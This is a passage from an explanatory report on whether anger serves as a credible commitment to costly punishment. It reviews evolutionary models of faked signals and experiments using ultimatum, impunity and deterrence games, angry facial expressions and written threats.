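Once proposers respond to signs of commitment, responders can gain by faking them. In the 4-euro game, a perfect faker looks exactly like a committed responder, so proposers offer each of them 2 with the same probability *q*. When offered 1 instead, the faker accepts and the committed responder refuses. The faker therefore earns 1 + *q* on average and the committed responder 2*q*. If *q* is 0.8, that is 1.80 euros against 1.60, so fakers become more common. Proposers keep offering 2 as long as at least a third of the people who look committed really are, which allows up to two fakers for every committed responder. With more fakers than that, proposers offer 1, and committed responders refuse it and earn nothing.

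A small cost of faking is enough to prevent this. The faker's advantage is 1 − *q*, or 20 cents in the example, so fakers lose out if keeping up the act costs them more than that and costs sincere people nothing. An angry expression therefore has to be only a little harder to keep up for people who don't mean it, but most models of visible preferences leave out whatever makes faking harder. The economists Robson and Samuelson, quoted by Heller and Mohlin, objected to this omission: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". They want models in which preferences, signals and reactions to signals all evolve together.

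Heller and Mohlin partly address this with a model in which individuals inherit a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels directly reduce fitness, but give a chance of deceiving less sophisticated people. A successful deceiver sees the other person's preferences and can make them expect whatever the deceiver likes. When deception fails, or both people have the same level, each sees the other's preferences correctly.

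Suppose everyone cooperates and this gives the highest total payoff. Cooperation is stable if the gain from cheating is smaller than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception, and breaks down if the gain is larger. To calculate the effective cost, each higher level's cost is divided by the probability that someone at that level deceives a person at the lowest one, and the smallest result is used. If the only useful level costs 0.3 and deception works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6, so cooperation is stable when cheating gains 0.5. If deception works three-quarters of the time, the effective cost falls to 0.4 and cooperation breaks down.

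The proof relies on a vengeful preference: people are content to cooperate with those who cooperate, but would rather punish anyone who does something else, even if punishing lowers their own material payoff. A taste for punishment can therefore help keep a population stable despite the possibility of deception, provided that deception takes enough resources. The proof does not show how the taste would become common in the first place. The model also assumes that people of equal sophistication read each other perfectly, which rules out deception between equals, although real deceivers are usually about as clever as the people around them.

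### The greenbeard objection

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene would spread because its carriers would help others who carry it. Biologists now call any such gene a greenbeard. It has to produce a sign, the ability to recognise the sign, and the helpful behaviour. If different genes produced these three traits, a mutant who kept the beard but stopped helping would do better than everyone else, and its descendants would take over.

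Some microbes avoid the problem. In one social amoeba, a single gene makes a protein that sticks its carriers together when food is scarce, so cells without the gene cannot join the group. Critics of Frank's theory say it needs a single gene to link an emotional expression to a complicated human disposition in the same way, but biologists doubt that any gene could do this.

Frank has two replies, neither of them very strong. He first argues that fakers would have difficulty copying a complex signal, as in his example of the viceroy and monarch butterflies. But the viceroy is a different species and had to evolve the monarch's markings separately. A human faker can inherit an angry face from sincere ancestors and lose only the willingness to take revenge when it harms them. Frank also argues that sincere people can change their signal when fakers catch up. But a new signal for cooperation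 is useless until at least two people share it, whereas a single faker can benefit from an established one immediately. In models with changing beard colours, selfishness tends to dominate for long periods, interrupted by short periods of altruism, unless something else keeps the altruists together.

The critics' argument about cooperation leaves out an advantage of threats. A committed responder needs only a selfish proposer who recognises the commitment, whereas carriers of a greenbeard gene need other carriers to recognise and help them. Proposers benefit from being good at spotting commitment, whether or not they are vengeful themselves. An angry face may also have predicted an attack long before anyone used it to threaten costly revenge. If so, the first avengers would have met people who already took anger seriously. This is speculation, but it would help to explain how a vengeful temper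 got started when it was still rare.

It still does not stop fakers. The best protection against them is a record of past behaviour, as in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, because the surest way to become known for rejecting low offers is to reject some. People judge such a reputation by the behaviour itself, not by a sign that happens to go with it, so it is not a greenbeard. But people can also build this record by calculation, so anger adds something only if it deters those who know nothing about the angry person's past, and they are the easiest to fool.

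### When people can choose their partners

Proposers in these models have to deal with whichever responder they meet. A proposer who could choose would avoid the visibly committed responder and keep 3 euros by dealing with someone easier. A bad temper might then protect people from being cheated but leave them with nobody to trade with. Visible honesty attracts partners, because people look for those they can trust. Partner choice is therefore much better at explaining why people evolved to keep promises than why they evolved to take revenge.

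Wang and Wu analyse what evolves when everyone can choose a partner. They assume that a match lasts only if no two people would both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Purely selfish people can get stuck in arrangements with a low total payoff. People who care only about the total payoff avoid this, but they accept too small a share.

Two mixtures of these motives do better when people can see each other's preferences. People of the first type want the highest joint payoff first, and then as large a share of it as possible. If their partner takes too much, they leave, find someone of their own type and split the proceeds equally. People of the second, parochial type care only about dealing with their own kind, and want the highest joint payoff when they do. If preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. People of the first type may hesitate to leave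 a bad partner because the next one might be worse. Parochial people lose nothing by leaving an outsider, since they get no satisfaction from dealing with outsiders.

Leaving a bad partner protects people in this model, as punishment does in the ultimatum game. This suggests that a taste for costly punishment would evolve more easily where people could not get away from those who wronged them. Wang and Wu assume that dissatisfied people can easily find each other and pair up, which may be reasonable for trading partners or friends. But people don't choose who steals from them, so Jones could not have protected his briefcase by looking for someone more honest than Smith.

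## Do people reject unfair offers out of anger?

In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of 2 euros out of 10 costs the proposer 8 euros. The refusal also makes the two players equal, with nothing each, and lets an angry responder reject an insult. Experimenters therefore cannot tell from refusals alone what the responder wanted.

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps the 8 euros even if the responder refuses, so a refusal punishes nobody and makes the shares more unequal. If people still refuse, anger seems to be making them disregard the consequences.

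The main rival to anger as an explanation of rejection is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a responder who has less than the proposer values an outcome at

own money − α × (proposer's money − own money),

where α measures how much the responder minds being behind. Accepting 2 euros out of 10 is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting them in the ultimatum game is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3, without having to be angry. In the impunity game rejecting is worth −8α, which is always less than 2 − 6α. Even people who hate being behind should therefore take the money.

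### Refusals that hurt nobody else

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues compared the ultimatum and impunity games in three studies. Responders stated in advance which offers they would reject in one study, answered a single unfair offer in another, and answered a series of offers with a fixed number of unfair ones in the third. Between 60 and 70 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the impunity game. The impunity game rate was similar in a private version, in which the proposer never learned of the response, so a refusal could not even convey displeasure.

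Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust commits people to behaving consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, their reputation for keeping commitments. But responders rejected unfair offers about half as often when rejection no longer harmed the proposer, so the effect of rejecting did matter to many of them.

Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity*, scanned the brains of 15 students who each played the impunity game ten times. The students rejected about 45 percent of the unfair offers. Those who rejected more had more activity in the right anterior insula, a brain region involved in anger and disgust. But the insula also responds to physical pain, and 15 people are too few for a reliable correlation.

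Yamagishi's responders may have felt watched, because an experimenter collected their envelopes and later returned them with any money they had earned. Ma, Li and colleagues therefore repeated the impunity game under stricter secrecy with 427 students in China (*Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, 2012). Each student picked an envelope containing an offer and the cash, carried it into a cubicle, and either took the money or left it in the envelope. Students then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Some students chose alone, while an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched the others. The table gives the percentage who refused 2 yuan out of 10.

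| | Proposer would learn of the decision | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

Almost a third of the students refused the money even when nobody would know. Ma and colleagues attribute this to negative emotions, since these students had no reputation to protect. But rejection was far more common when the proposer or the experimenter would find out. Many students apparently refused in order to show their displeasure, or to avoid looking like people who put up with unfairness.

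Even the 31.3 percent may not all have been angry. The same students marked on a sheet which of nine splits they would refuse, with no money at stake. In the fully private condition, 35.9 percent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, but 23.9 percent said they would refuse 8. An offer of 8 is unlikely to make anyone angry. Some students may have felt uncomfortable taking the larger share, and others may have misunderstood the game or answered carelessly. Confusion or carelessness would also produce some refusals of low offers, so anger probably doesn't explain all of them.

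### An experiment with real proposers

The Chinese study used fictitious proposers, and Takagishi's experimenters programmed the offers in advance. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) used real proposers. The researchers brought 156 students to a laboratory in groups of 14 to 18, made half of each group proposers, and paired them at random with responders for 48 games. In each game the proposer could split the money equally or keep 80 percent of it.

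The ultimatum game and the impunity game alternated every 12 rounds, and only the responders knew which one they were playing. Proposers therefore could not make meaner offers when they were safe from punishment, and unfair offers were about equally common in both games. Proposers saw only their total points, and only after the last game, so responders could not build a reputation for toughness by rejecting offers.

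Responders rejected 33.3 percent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 percent in the impunity game. Yet they said afterwards that unfair offers had made them angrier, more envious and less happy in the impunity game. Buskens and colleagues suggest that being unable to punish frustrated them. Their anger was still fairly mild, averaging 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Four responders in each session also wore electrodes on the scalp and face. Unfair offers made them frown very slightly more. This effect was strongest in the impunity game among prosocial responders, those who gave weight to other people's earnings in a separate test. But frowning did not predict who would reject an offer in the ultimatum game. Prosocial responders also did not reject more often if their resting brain activity had a pattern that researchers associate with proneness to anger.

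In the ultimatum game, prosocial responders rejected 46 percent of unfair offers, while more self-interested responders rejected 27 percent. Among prosocial responders, rejection was also related to a brain response about 0.3 seconds after the offer appeared, which researchers link to violated expectations. Buskens and colleagues take this as evidence that people reject unfair offers because of their social preferences, meaning what they want other people to get, rather than anger.

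The difference between the two games is convincing, but the brain recordings are much weaker evidence. A stronger brain response was associated with more rejection at one electrode and less at another. A violated expectation might also be the beginning of anger, as in the economic model in which people become angry when they get less than they expected. Responders described their emotions only after all 48 games. Among the self-interested responders, those who reported more anger rejected more often, but they may have remembered being angrier because they had rejected offers.

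### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Source of the offers | Rejected in the ultimatum game | Rejected in the impunity game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Experimenters controlled which offers responders answered | 60–70% | 30–40% |
| Takagishi and colleagues | Programmed in advance | not played | about 45% |
| Ma and colleagues | Invented proposers | not played | 31–59% |
| Buskens and colleagues | Real proposers | 33.3% | 6.5% |

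Buskens and colleagues suspect that responders in earlier studies doubted whether their decisions affected a real person. This could make the two games look more alike, because nobody can punish an imaginary proposer in either. Such doubts less easily explain why a third of people turned down money they could have kept.

The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain the conflict either. In 1995 the economists Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick found almost no rejection in the impunity game, and Yamagishi's group blamed this on instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used both words and still found little rejection. Being watched can't be the reason either. Computers in their laboratory recorded every choice, which should have raised the rejection rate if observation makes people more likely to refuse, as it did in China.

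Repetition may have mattered more. The Dutch responders received about ten unfair offers in each game, and a refusal that is satisfying once may seem pointless by the tenth time. But Takagishi's students also played ten games and rejected almost half of the unfair offers. Unlike those students, the Dutch responders switched to the ultimatum game and back, which must have made it obvious that refusing achieved nothing in the other game. This contrast between the games seems the most plausible explanation, but none of these experiments tested it separately. The studies also differed in country and in the amount of money at stake. The Chinese students who refused gave up only 2 yuan, about 30 US cents.

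Despite the conflict, the studies that included both games found less rejection in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game. Rejection fell by about half in Yamagishi's experiments and by four-fifths in the Dutch one. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026), a review of 31 studies, likewise reports that responders are most likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game and least likely in the impunity game.

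### Does the commitment theory need pointless refusals?

Buskens and colleagues test a version of the commitment theory in which anger overrides any concern for consequences. If this version were right, people would reject unfair offers about equally often in both games, and the Dutch responders clearly did not. But the angry people Frank and Hirshleifer describe accept a loss to make the wrongdoer suffer, so they have no reason to accept it if the wrongdoer will not suffer.

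Ben, for example, was willing to pay 10 euros only because Ann would lose 50. If she had insurance that replaced whatever he destroyed, he would keep his 10 euros. Paying anyway would not deter her, because she would lose nothing. Hirshleifer's model therefore predicts frequent rejection in the ultimatum game and very little in the impunity game, which is what Buskens and colleagues found.

The theory requires people to punish at a loss to themselves, but it doesn't require them to be indifferent to whether the punishment hurts anyone. The Dutch responders showed the kind of behaviour the theory requires when they rejected a third of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game, even though they could not build a reputation by doing so. This result doesn't show why people evolved to behave that way.

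Some pointless refusals are still compatible with the theory. If our ancestors rarely met wrongdoers they couldn't hurt, a temper that made no exception for such cases would have done them little harm. Or the refusals may have nothing to do with punishment. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) suggests that people who refuse in the impunity game want to signal that they will have no part in an unfair deal. But nobody receives the signal in the private version, so this can't fully explain refusals there unless people also care about what they learn about themselves by refusing.

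The Dutch experiment also leaves open whether anger causes rejection in the ultimatum game. Responders may have wanted to punish because they were angry, and held back from rejecting offers in the impunity game because rejection there doesn't punish the proposer. Or they may have had a calm preference for punishing unfair people, with anger as a by-product. Experimenters can separate these possibilities only by changing how angry people are, or what they think they are angry about.

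### Blaming the anger on something else

In *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, Pillutla and Murnighan (1996) proposed that responders see a small offer as unfair, become angry and then act spitefully. (Rejecting an offer because the proposer was unfair counts as vengeance in this report.) They found that anger explained rejections better than perceived unfairness did. But responders had described their feelings before deciding, and doing so may have influenced their decisions.

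Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin (2009), in *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tried to weaken the link between anger and rejection. In their first main study, students read a story about a teaching assistant who humiliates a student, then described a real event that had made them angry. Some also read a warning that this task could leave people angry for 15 to 20 minutes. All the students then played what they thought was an unrelated ultimatum game against another student, although the experimenters had set the offers. An offer of $1 out of $10 was rejected by 93 percent of those who had not read the warning, compared with 59 percent of those who had.

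The warning had also asked students not to let these feelings influence them, so perhaps they were just following instructions. A second study removed that instruction and had students describe ordinary events that were unlikely to upset anyone. Without a warning, 80 percent rejected an offer of $1, compared with 50 percent of those who read that the task made people angry and 78 percent of those who read that it made people sad.

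Students who had read the warning about anger considered the offer just as unfair as the others and reported about as much anger. They were less likely to reject the offer, apparently because they thought the proposer had not caused all of their anger. This is better evidence that anger contributes to rejection than any correlation between the two, although each group that received the low offer had fewer than 30 students. But at least half of the students who read the warning still rejected the offer, so either the warning left much of the anger in place or people also reject offers for other reasons.

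Studies of personality have had less consistent results. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, had 143 adults play a version in which unfair offers came with insults such as "come on, loser!!!". Rejection was related to people's anger but not to their irritability. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found more rejection among people who generally had more positive and fewer negative feelings, perhaps because they thought they deserved better. This is evidence against the idea that people reject offers because they can't control their negative emotions, though a usually cheerful person might still reject an offer in a moment of anger.

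### Telling the proposer off

If responders reject unfair offers in order to express anger, they should reject fewer when they can express it without giving up money. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, tested this with pairs of students who had $20 to divide. In one version, the responder could send the proposer a written message along with the decision. Without messages, responders rejected 12 of 20 offers of $4 or less (60 percent). When they could send messages, they rejected 6 of 19 (32 percent).

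Most of the messages that responders wrote about low offers were angry. One responder accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Another claimed to prefer getting nothing and leaving the proposer with a penny, but also accepted. The difference in rejection rates was barely statistically significant, even on a one-sided test, so it may be smaller than these percentages suggest.

Writing an angry message might relieve the anger, or it might let responders punish the proposer without giving up money. Xiao and Houser add that responders may fear that accepting a low offer looks like accepting an inferior position, and that a protest can correct this impression.

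Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, tested whether people punish less after expressing their feelings privately or telling the other person about them. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people do best jointly if both cooperate, but each earns more by not cooperating when the other does. Participants could then spend up to 9 cents to take ten times as much from their partner, whose choices came from a computer program. When a partner had exploited them, participants punished slightly less if they could first tell that partner how they felt. Rating their feelings privately made no difference to this punishment.

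It seems that people want the wrongdoer to know they are angry, and that venting is not enough. This fits the Chinese impunity experiment, in which unobserved students refused more often if the proposer would find out. But angry messages did not fully replace punishment. Most of the punishment in the prisoner's dilemma remained even when participants could communicate, and responders still rejected a third of the low offers in Xiao and Houser's experiment. If a message could fully replace punishment, a proposer who didn't mind being scolded would have nothing to fear from an angry responder.

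### Unequal shares or unfair intentions?

Inequity aversion could explain rejections without anger, but it implies that only the final amounts matter. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Sally Blount in which responders were more likely to accept small offers from a random device than from a person. The amounts were equally unequal in both cases, so responders must have cared about who was to blame.

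How much a proposer is to blame can also depend on what else they could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested this with ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between two fixed splits. Responders punished less if the proposer had no kinder alternative. *Reciprocity models revisited* (Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer, 2024) used similar games, in which 427 responders each decided whether to reject a split that gave the proposer 8 and them 2.

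| Proposer's other option (proposer's share, responder's share) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 57% |
| 3–7 | 48% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 35% |
| 9–1 | 32% |

If people cared only about inequality, all four percentages would be the same. Responders seem to have partly excused proposers who could have avoided the 8–2 split only by taking the smaller share themselves. About a third of responders rejected the split even when the proposer had no choice, which suggests that many people dislike the inequality itself. But rejecting it cost responders little money on average, because Hinz and colleagues paid only about one responder in ten, for a single game.

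The commitment theory predicts that anger responds to intentions, but people can also judge intentions calmly. Economists have built several models of reciprocity in which people prefer to return kindness and unkindness, and none requires the responder to feel anything.

*Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,370 people in which many responders chose not to find out whether an offer was unfair. Presumably they expected that they would want to reject an unfair offer if they saw it, and preferred to keep the money. Their urge to punish may be hard to resist once they know an offer is unfair, but it would do little to deter a proposer who expects them not to look.

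## Do angry faces and spoken threats change what others do?

A bad temper protects people only if others notice it before they act and treat them better because of it. The experiments on rejected offers mostly don't show whether this happens, because the proposers knew nothing about the responders. In other experiments, researchers showed proposers an angry face or let responders write threats before the proposers decided what to offer. Even if proposers offer more in response, we still need to know whether people who look or sound angry punish more often.

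### An angry face and a demand for 70 percent

Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker tested the effect of angry faces in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). They ran an ultimatum game online with 870 people and $1 to divide. Before making an offer, each proposer saw a written demand and a short film of the responder's face. An actress played the responder, looking angry in one film and neutral in the other. She demanded half the money from some proposers and 70 percent from others.

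Responders often reject offers below half, so a demand for half is believable without anger. A demand for 70 percent is harder to believe, because the responder would have to turn down an equal split to carry out the threat. The angry face raised offers when the actress demanded 70 percent, but made no difference when she demanded half. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger made a doubtful threat more credible, rather than swaying proposers in some other way. This is plausible, but proposers who already meant to offer half had little reason to offer more to someone who asked only for half, however angry she looked.

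Another result fits the theory less well. According to Medical Xpress' *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), the angry face also raised offers when the experimenters told proposers that it belonged to a "typical responder" rather than to their own partner. Someone else's anger helps you predict whether your partner will reject an offer only if you take it as a sign of how responders in general feel. Some of the effect may therefore not depend on recognising a particular person's commitment.

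Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) agree that an angry face is a signal, but think that natural selection shaped its muscle movements to make the angry person look stronger. A strong person has less to lose from a fight, so their threat to fight can be believable without any commitment. A responder in an online game can only accept or reject an offer, so strength is no use to them, but proposers may still react to a strong-looking face out of habit. The two explanations are compatible, since people have more reason to give way to someone who is both likely to retaliate and able to do serious harm.

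An angry face may also lower offers slightly. In *Shall I Show My Emotions?*, Ferracci, Giuliani and colleagues (2021) had 115 people divide an imaginary euro with a series of responders after seeing each one's photograph. They offered angry-looking responders 34.1 cents on average, neutral ones 34.6 and happy ones 35. The half-cent difference between angry and neutral faces is negligible, especially in a game without real money, but it is in the opposite direction from the result with the actress.

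The photographs came without any demand, so proposers could not tell what the responders were angry about. Ferracci and colleagues draw on an earlier suggestion that people make concessions when someone is angry about an offer, because they learn what that person will refuse, but not when the anger seems directed at them personally. This fits Hirshleifer's model, in which Ann had no reason to share with Ben if he felt hostile to her whatever she did. Ferracci and colleagues also cite research in which anger backfired because the other person became angry in return.

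### Does feigned anger work?

The actress's anger was posed and still got her higher offers, so pretending to be angry can work, at least on a stranger who sees only one short film. Reed told Medical Xpress, "We were surprised to find that the expression had an effect". The abstract of the 2014 paper describes angry expressions as honest signals, but the experiment could not test whether they are honest, because the actress never had to accept or reject an offer.

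This isn't necessarily a problem for the theory. People who fake anger could benefit from other people's real anger, as viceroy butterflies benefit from resembling monarchs. But this works only if an angry appearance predicts reasonably well who will punish. Similarly, in the smile experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, players who smiled more before a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more often, even when their smiles looked contrived. In a comparable test for anger, real responders would choose their own expressions, and researchers would check whether those who looked angrier rejected low offers more often.

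### Guessing from a photograph who will refuse

The closest experiment to such a test is in *Predictably Angry*, by van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014). They photographed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them what game they would play. Each student then received an offer of either 5 or 2 euros out of 9 from a real proposer. All 62 students offered 5 euros accepted, while 20 of the 69 offered 2 euros refused.

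Other students, in Amsterdam, then looked at pairs of responders who had been offered 2 euros. Only one in each pair had rejected the offer, and the observers tried to pick which one. They earned 5 euros for each correct answer in four randomly chosen pairs. Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the published version, *Predictably Angry* (2017), describes this as 10 percent better than guessing. Observers who saw silent videos were right 51.7 percent of the time, which could easily be luck.

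Recognition at this level is better than chance but too weak to make a taste for rejection profitable in the 4-euro game. The test was hard because observers saw strangers with neutral expressions for a few seconds at most. People who live together have much more information about each other. But if a lack of information explained the weak recognition, the videos should have helped, and observers did worse with them.

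The best clue in the photographs was facial asymmetry, which was unexpected. Responders with more asymmetric faces rejected the low offer more often, and an observer who always picked the more asymmetric face would have been right 69 percent of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that asymmetry may reflect disturbances in early development that also make emotional impulses harder to control. If so, asymmetry would be hard to fake, but it would be a by-product of whatever makes people hot-tempered, not a signal that evolved to warn others. The link could also be a coincidence, because the study had only 20 rejecters and examined many facial traits, although a pilot study with 28 responders found a similar difference.

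Observers did better, at about 62 percent, with the seven rejecters who had the highest scores for anger. But software could measure the angry reactions of only 25 responders, so the researchers estimated the anger of the rest from the asymmetry of their faces. Observers also relied on asymmetry, so they would have done well with these seven people whether or not the seven were especially angry.

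Before the game, the students in Tilburg had also acted out anger for the camera. The software measured just as much anger in those who later accepted the low offer as in those who later rejected it. Posed anger therefore did not predict who would refuse, even though the actress's posed anger had raised offers. Van Leeuwen and colleagues mention another experiment in which proposers offered more to responders who looked trustworthy, although those responders did not insist on higher offers than anyone else.

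People can learn more from each other's past behaviour. In ultimatum game experiments, responders raised the smallest offer they would accept when later proposers could see their record. They apparently understood that a reputation for refusing low offers can be valuable. But a calculating person would raise their minimum even without anger, so this result is not evidence of anger.

### Why anger depends on expectations

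Someone reading a written threat can't judge the sender's face. In the 4-euro game, a selfish responder's announcement was worthless, but an angry responder's might matter if making it changes what that responder expects.

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, model anger as the result of frustration. A player's frustration is

*F* = payoff expected at the start − best payoff still attainable,

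or zero if this is negative. A frustrated player then chooses as if the outcome were worth

own payoff − θ × *F* × other player's payoff,

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes the player want to hurt the other. Someone who isn't frustrated cares only about money.

In the simplest version of the model, frustrated people take it out on anyone, like a man who hits his thumb with a hammer and snaps at whoever is nearby. Battigalli and colleagues cite a study that found police receive more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when a local football team loses a game it was expected to win. This anger deters nobody, because its victims did nothing to provoke it and could not have avoided it. Two other versions limit the hostility to people whose actions or intentions are to blame.

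Dufwenberg and colleagues apply the simple version to what they call a deterrence game. Suppose Ann and Ben have $20 between them. If Ann shares, she keeps *a* dollars and Ben gets 20 − *a*. If she grabs, she keeps *b* dollars, which is always $10 more than *a*, and leaves Ben 20 − *b*. Ben can accept this or punish her, which leaves both with nothing.

Suppose Ben expects Ann to share, and she grabs. He expected 20 − *a*, and the most he can still get is 20 − *b*, so his frustration is

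*F* = (20 − *a*) − (20 − *b*) = *b* − *a*.

Accepting is therefore worth (20 − *b*) − θ(*b* − *a*)*b* to him. Punishing is worth 0, because neither of them gets any money. He prefers to punish if accepting is worth less than that, which happens when

θ > (20 − *b*)/((*b* − *a*)*b*).

If *a* is 9 and *b* is 19, Ben expected $11 and can now get only $1. He punishes if θ is above 1/190, or about 0.005. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 15, he expected $15 and can still get $5, and he punishes only if θ is above 1/30, or about 0.033. In both cases he is $10 short of what he expected, but punishing costs him more in the second case and takes less from Ann. With a θ of 0.01, he would punish in the first case and accept in the second.

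Now suppose Ben expects Ann to grab, and plans to accept. With *b* at 19, he expects $1 and gets $1, so *F* is zero. The θ term disappears, and he accepts the dollar however large his θ is. If he thinks Ann is equally likely to share or grab, and plans to accept either way, he expects $6. A grab then frustrates him half as much as if he had expected $11, so his θ has to be twice as large before he punishes.

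Whether Ben's temper protects him therefore depends on what both players expect. If they expect Ann to share, she shares because a grab would make Ben angry enough to punish her. If they expect her to grab, she grabs because Ben will put up with it. A bad temper protects only people who expect to be treated well, so people used to being cheated are the least protected.

The model is incomplete as a general account of anger because it doesn't cover anger at a wrong the victim expected. Many people would be angry with an employer who underpaid them every month, even if they had stopped expecting the full amount.

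Battigalli and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, a second player who gets angry never ends up with less money than one who doesn't. This supports the idea that anger could evolve, but equilibrium requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct, so the proof doesn't cover a temper that others fail to recognise.

### When responders can write threats

Suppose Ben writes, "If you grab, I will punish." If Ann believes him, she will share. If Ben thinks she believes him, he expects $11, so a grab would frustrate him and he would want to do what he threatened. The threat becomes credible because it raises his expectations. But this works only if they both take the message seriously. If Ben thinks Ann will ignore it, he still expects $1 and will accept that amount.

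Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants at Virginia Tech and reported the results in a February 2025 draft. Participants played 20 rounds with strangers. In half of the sessions, the second player could send the first a message of up to 140 characters. Participants played the deterrence game with five sets of payoffs, and a longer version in which the first player had to grab twice before the second could respond.

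Across both games, first players shared 40.8 percent of the time without messages and 58.2 percent with them. Slightly more than half of the messages were threats. In the deterrence game, first players shared 65.8 percent of the time after a threat and 46.4 percent after any other message. Responders who had threatened punished grabbing 43.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for those who had written something else.

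The last comparison suggests that threatening to punish commits people to doing it, but responders chose whether to threaten, and those more inclined to punish may have threatened more often. In a survey afterwards, those who sent more threats said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment. Dufwenberg and colleagues partly address this by comparing each person's own rounds, and still find more punishment after threats. But people may have threatened mainly in rounds when they already intended to punish.

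Responders punished about 30 percent of grabs with or without messages, so messages don't seem to have made responders as a group more willing to punish. The table gives the results for the deterrence game. Its second column shows how large θ has to be before a responder who expected sharing will punish.

| Cost of punishing | θ needed | Shared, without messages | Shared, with messages | Grabs punished, without messages | Grabs punished, with messages |
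|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.005 | 68.1% | 85.3% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| $2 | 0.011 | 65.3% | 74.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| $3 | 0.018 | 35.4% | 63.3% | 37.6% | 30.9% |
| $4 | 0.025 | 13.9% | 35.3% | 23.4% | 23.7% |
| $5 | 0.033 | 8.3% | 25.3% | 8.3% | 19.6% |

Punishment mostly became rarer as it became more expensive. The model predicts this, but most other theories would too. None of the differences in punishment between sessions with and without messages was statistically significant.

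Messages could have made responders more willing to punish even though the rate of punishment stayed flat. Responders can punish only if the other player grabs, and threats prevented many grabs, perhaps especially against the responders who would have punished. Dufwenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by asking responders beforehand how likely they were to punish a grab. In the deterrence game, the average answer rose from 38 percent without messages to 45 percent with them. Messages also made responders more optimistic, as the frustration model requires, raising their estimate of the chance of sharing from 31 to 45 percent.

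However, messages raised the chance of punishment that first players expected much more than they raised responders' willingness to punish. Without messages, first players put the chance at 41 percent, close to what responders planned. With messages, they put it at 60 percent, well above the 45 percent that responders planned. Much of the extra sharing therefore seems to have come from first players overestimating how likely responders were to carry out their threats. When a first player ignored a threat and grabbed anyway, the responder took the money more than half the time.

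This mattered most when punishing cost $5. With messages, a first player who grabbed kept $15 about four times out of five, so grabbing earned about $12 on average, while sharing paid only $5. A quarter of first players shared anyway, compared with 8 percent without messages. When punishing cost only $1, grabbing earned about $9.50 on average and sharing earned $9, so giving way to a threat cost only about 50 cents. Threats were thus fairly reliable when punishing was cheap and mostly bluffs when it was expensive, though even the expensive ones worked on some people.

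The participants found out after each round whether the responder had punished, so they could learn which threats to ignore. Threats showed no sign of losing their effect over 20 rounds. Bluffing might take longer to weaken their effect, or people might never get enough experience with any one kind of threat to notice the bluffing.

There is also some evidence that anger was involved. Responders rated their anger at a grab 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who rated it above 5 punished more often. Responders who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger than the others, which is consistent with threatening having raised their expectations. But responders answered these questions after the last round, when they may have been explaining their earlier decisions to themselves.

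### Angry threats between states

Leaders who threaten war face a similar problem. Yoon (2024), in *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, points out that Iraq ignored American threats over Kuwait in 1990, believed them in 1994 and ignored American threats again in 2003, although American power and institutions had changed little. Yoon suggests that the anger in leaders' statements helps explain such differences. Yoon labelled public speeches from crises between 1946 and 1996 by hand and found that angrier threats were more credible.

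Leaders may express more anger when they care more about the issue or already mean to fight, and an opponent could learn either of these things in other ways. Yoon's survey experiments avoid this problem by varying only the anger in the story. People who read angry statements thought the leader was more willing to use force, apparently because they thought the leader cared less about the losses from fighting. This is very close to Frank's account of why anger deters. But the participants were judging an imaginary adversary and had nothing to lose if they were wrong.

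In a second experiment, a leader's anger also made the public at home more concerned about the country's reputation. An angry speech might therefore make it harder for the leader to back down, even if the anger was faked or soon passed. The threat would then be credible because backing down would hurt the leader politically, and the speech would work like the house buyer's bet.

### Threats that nobody can take back

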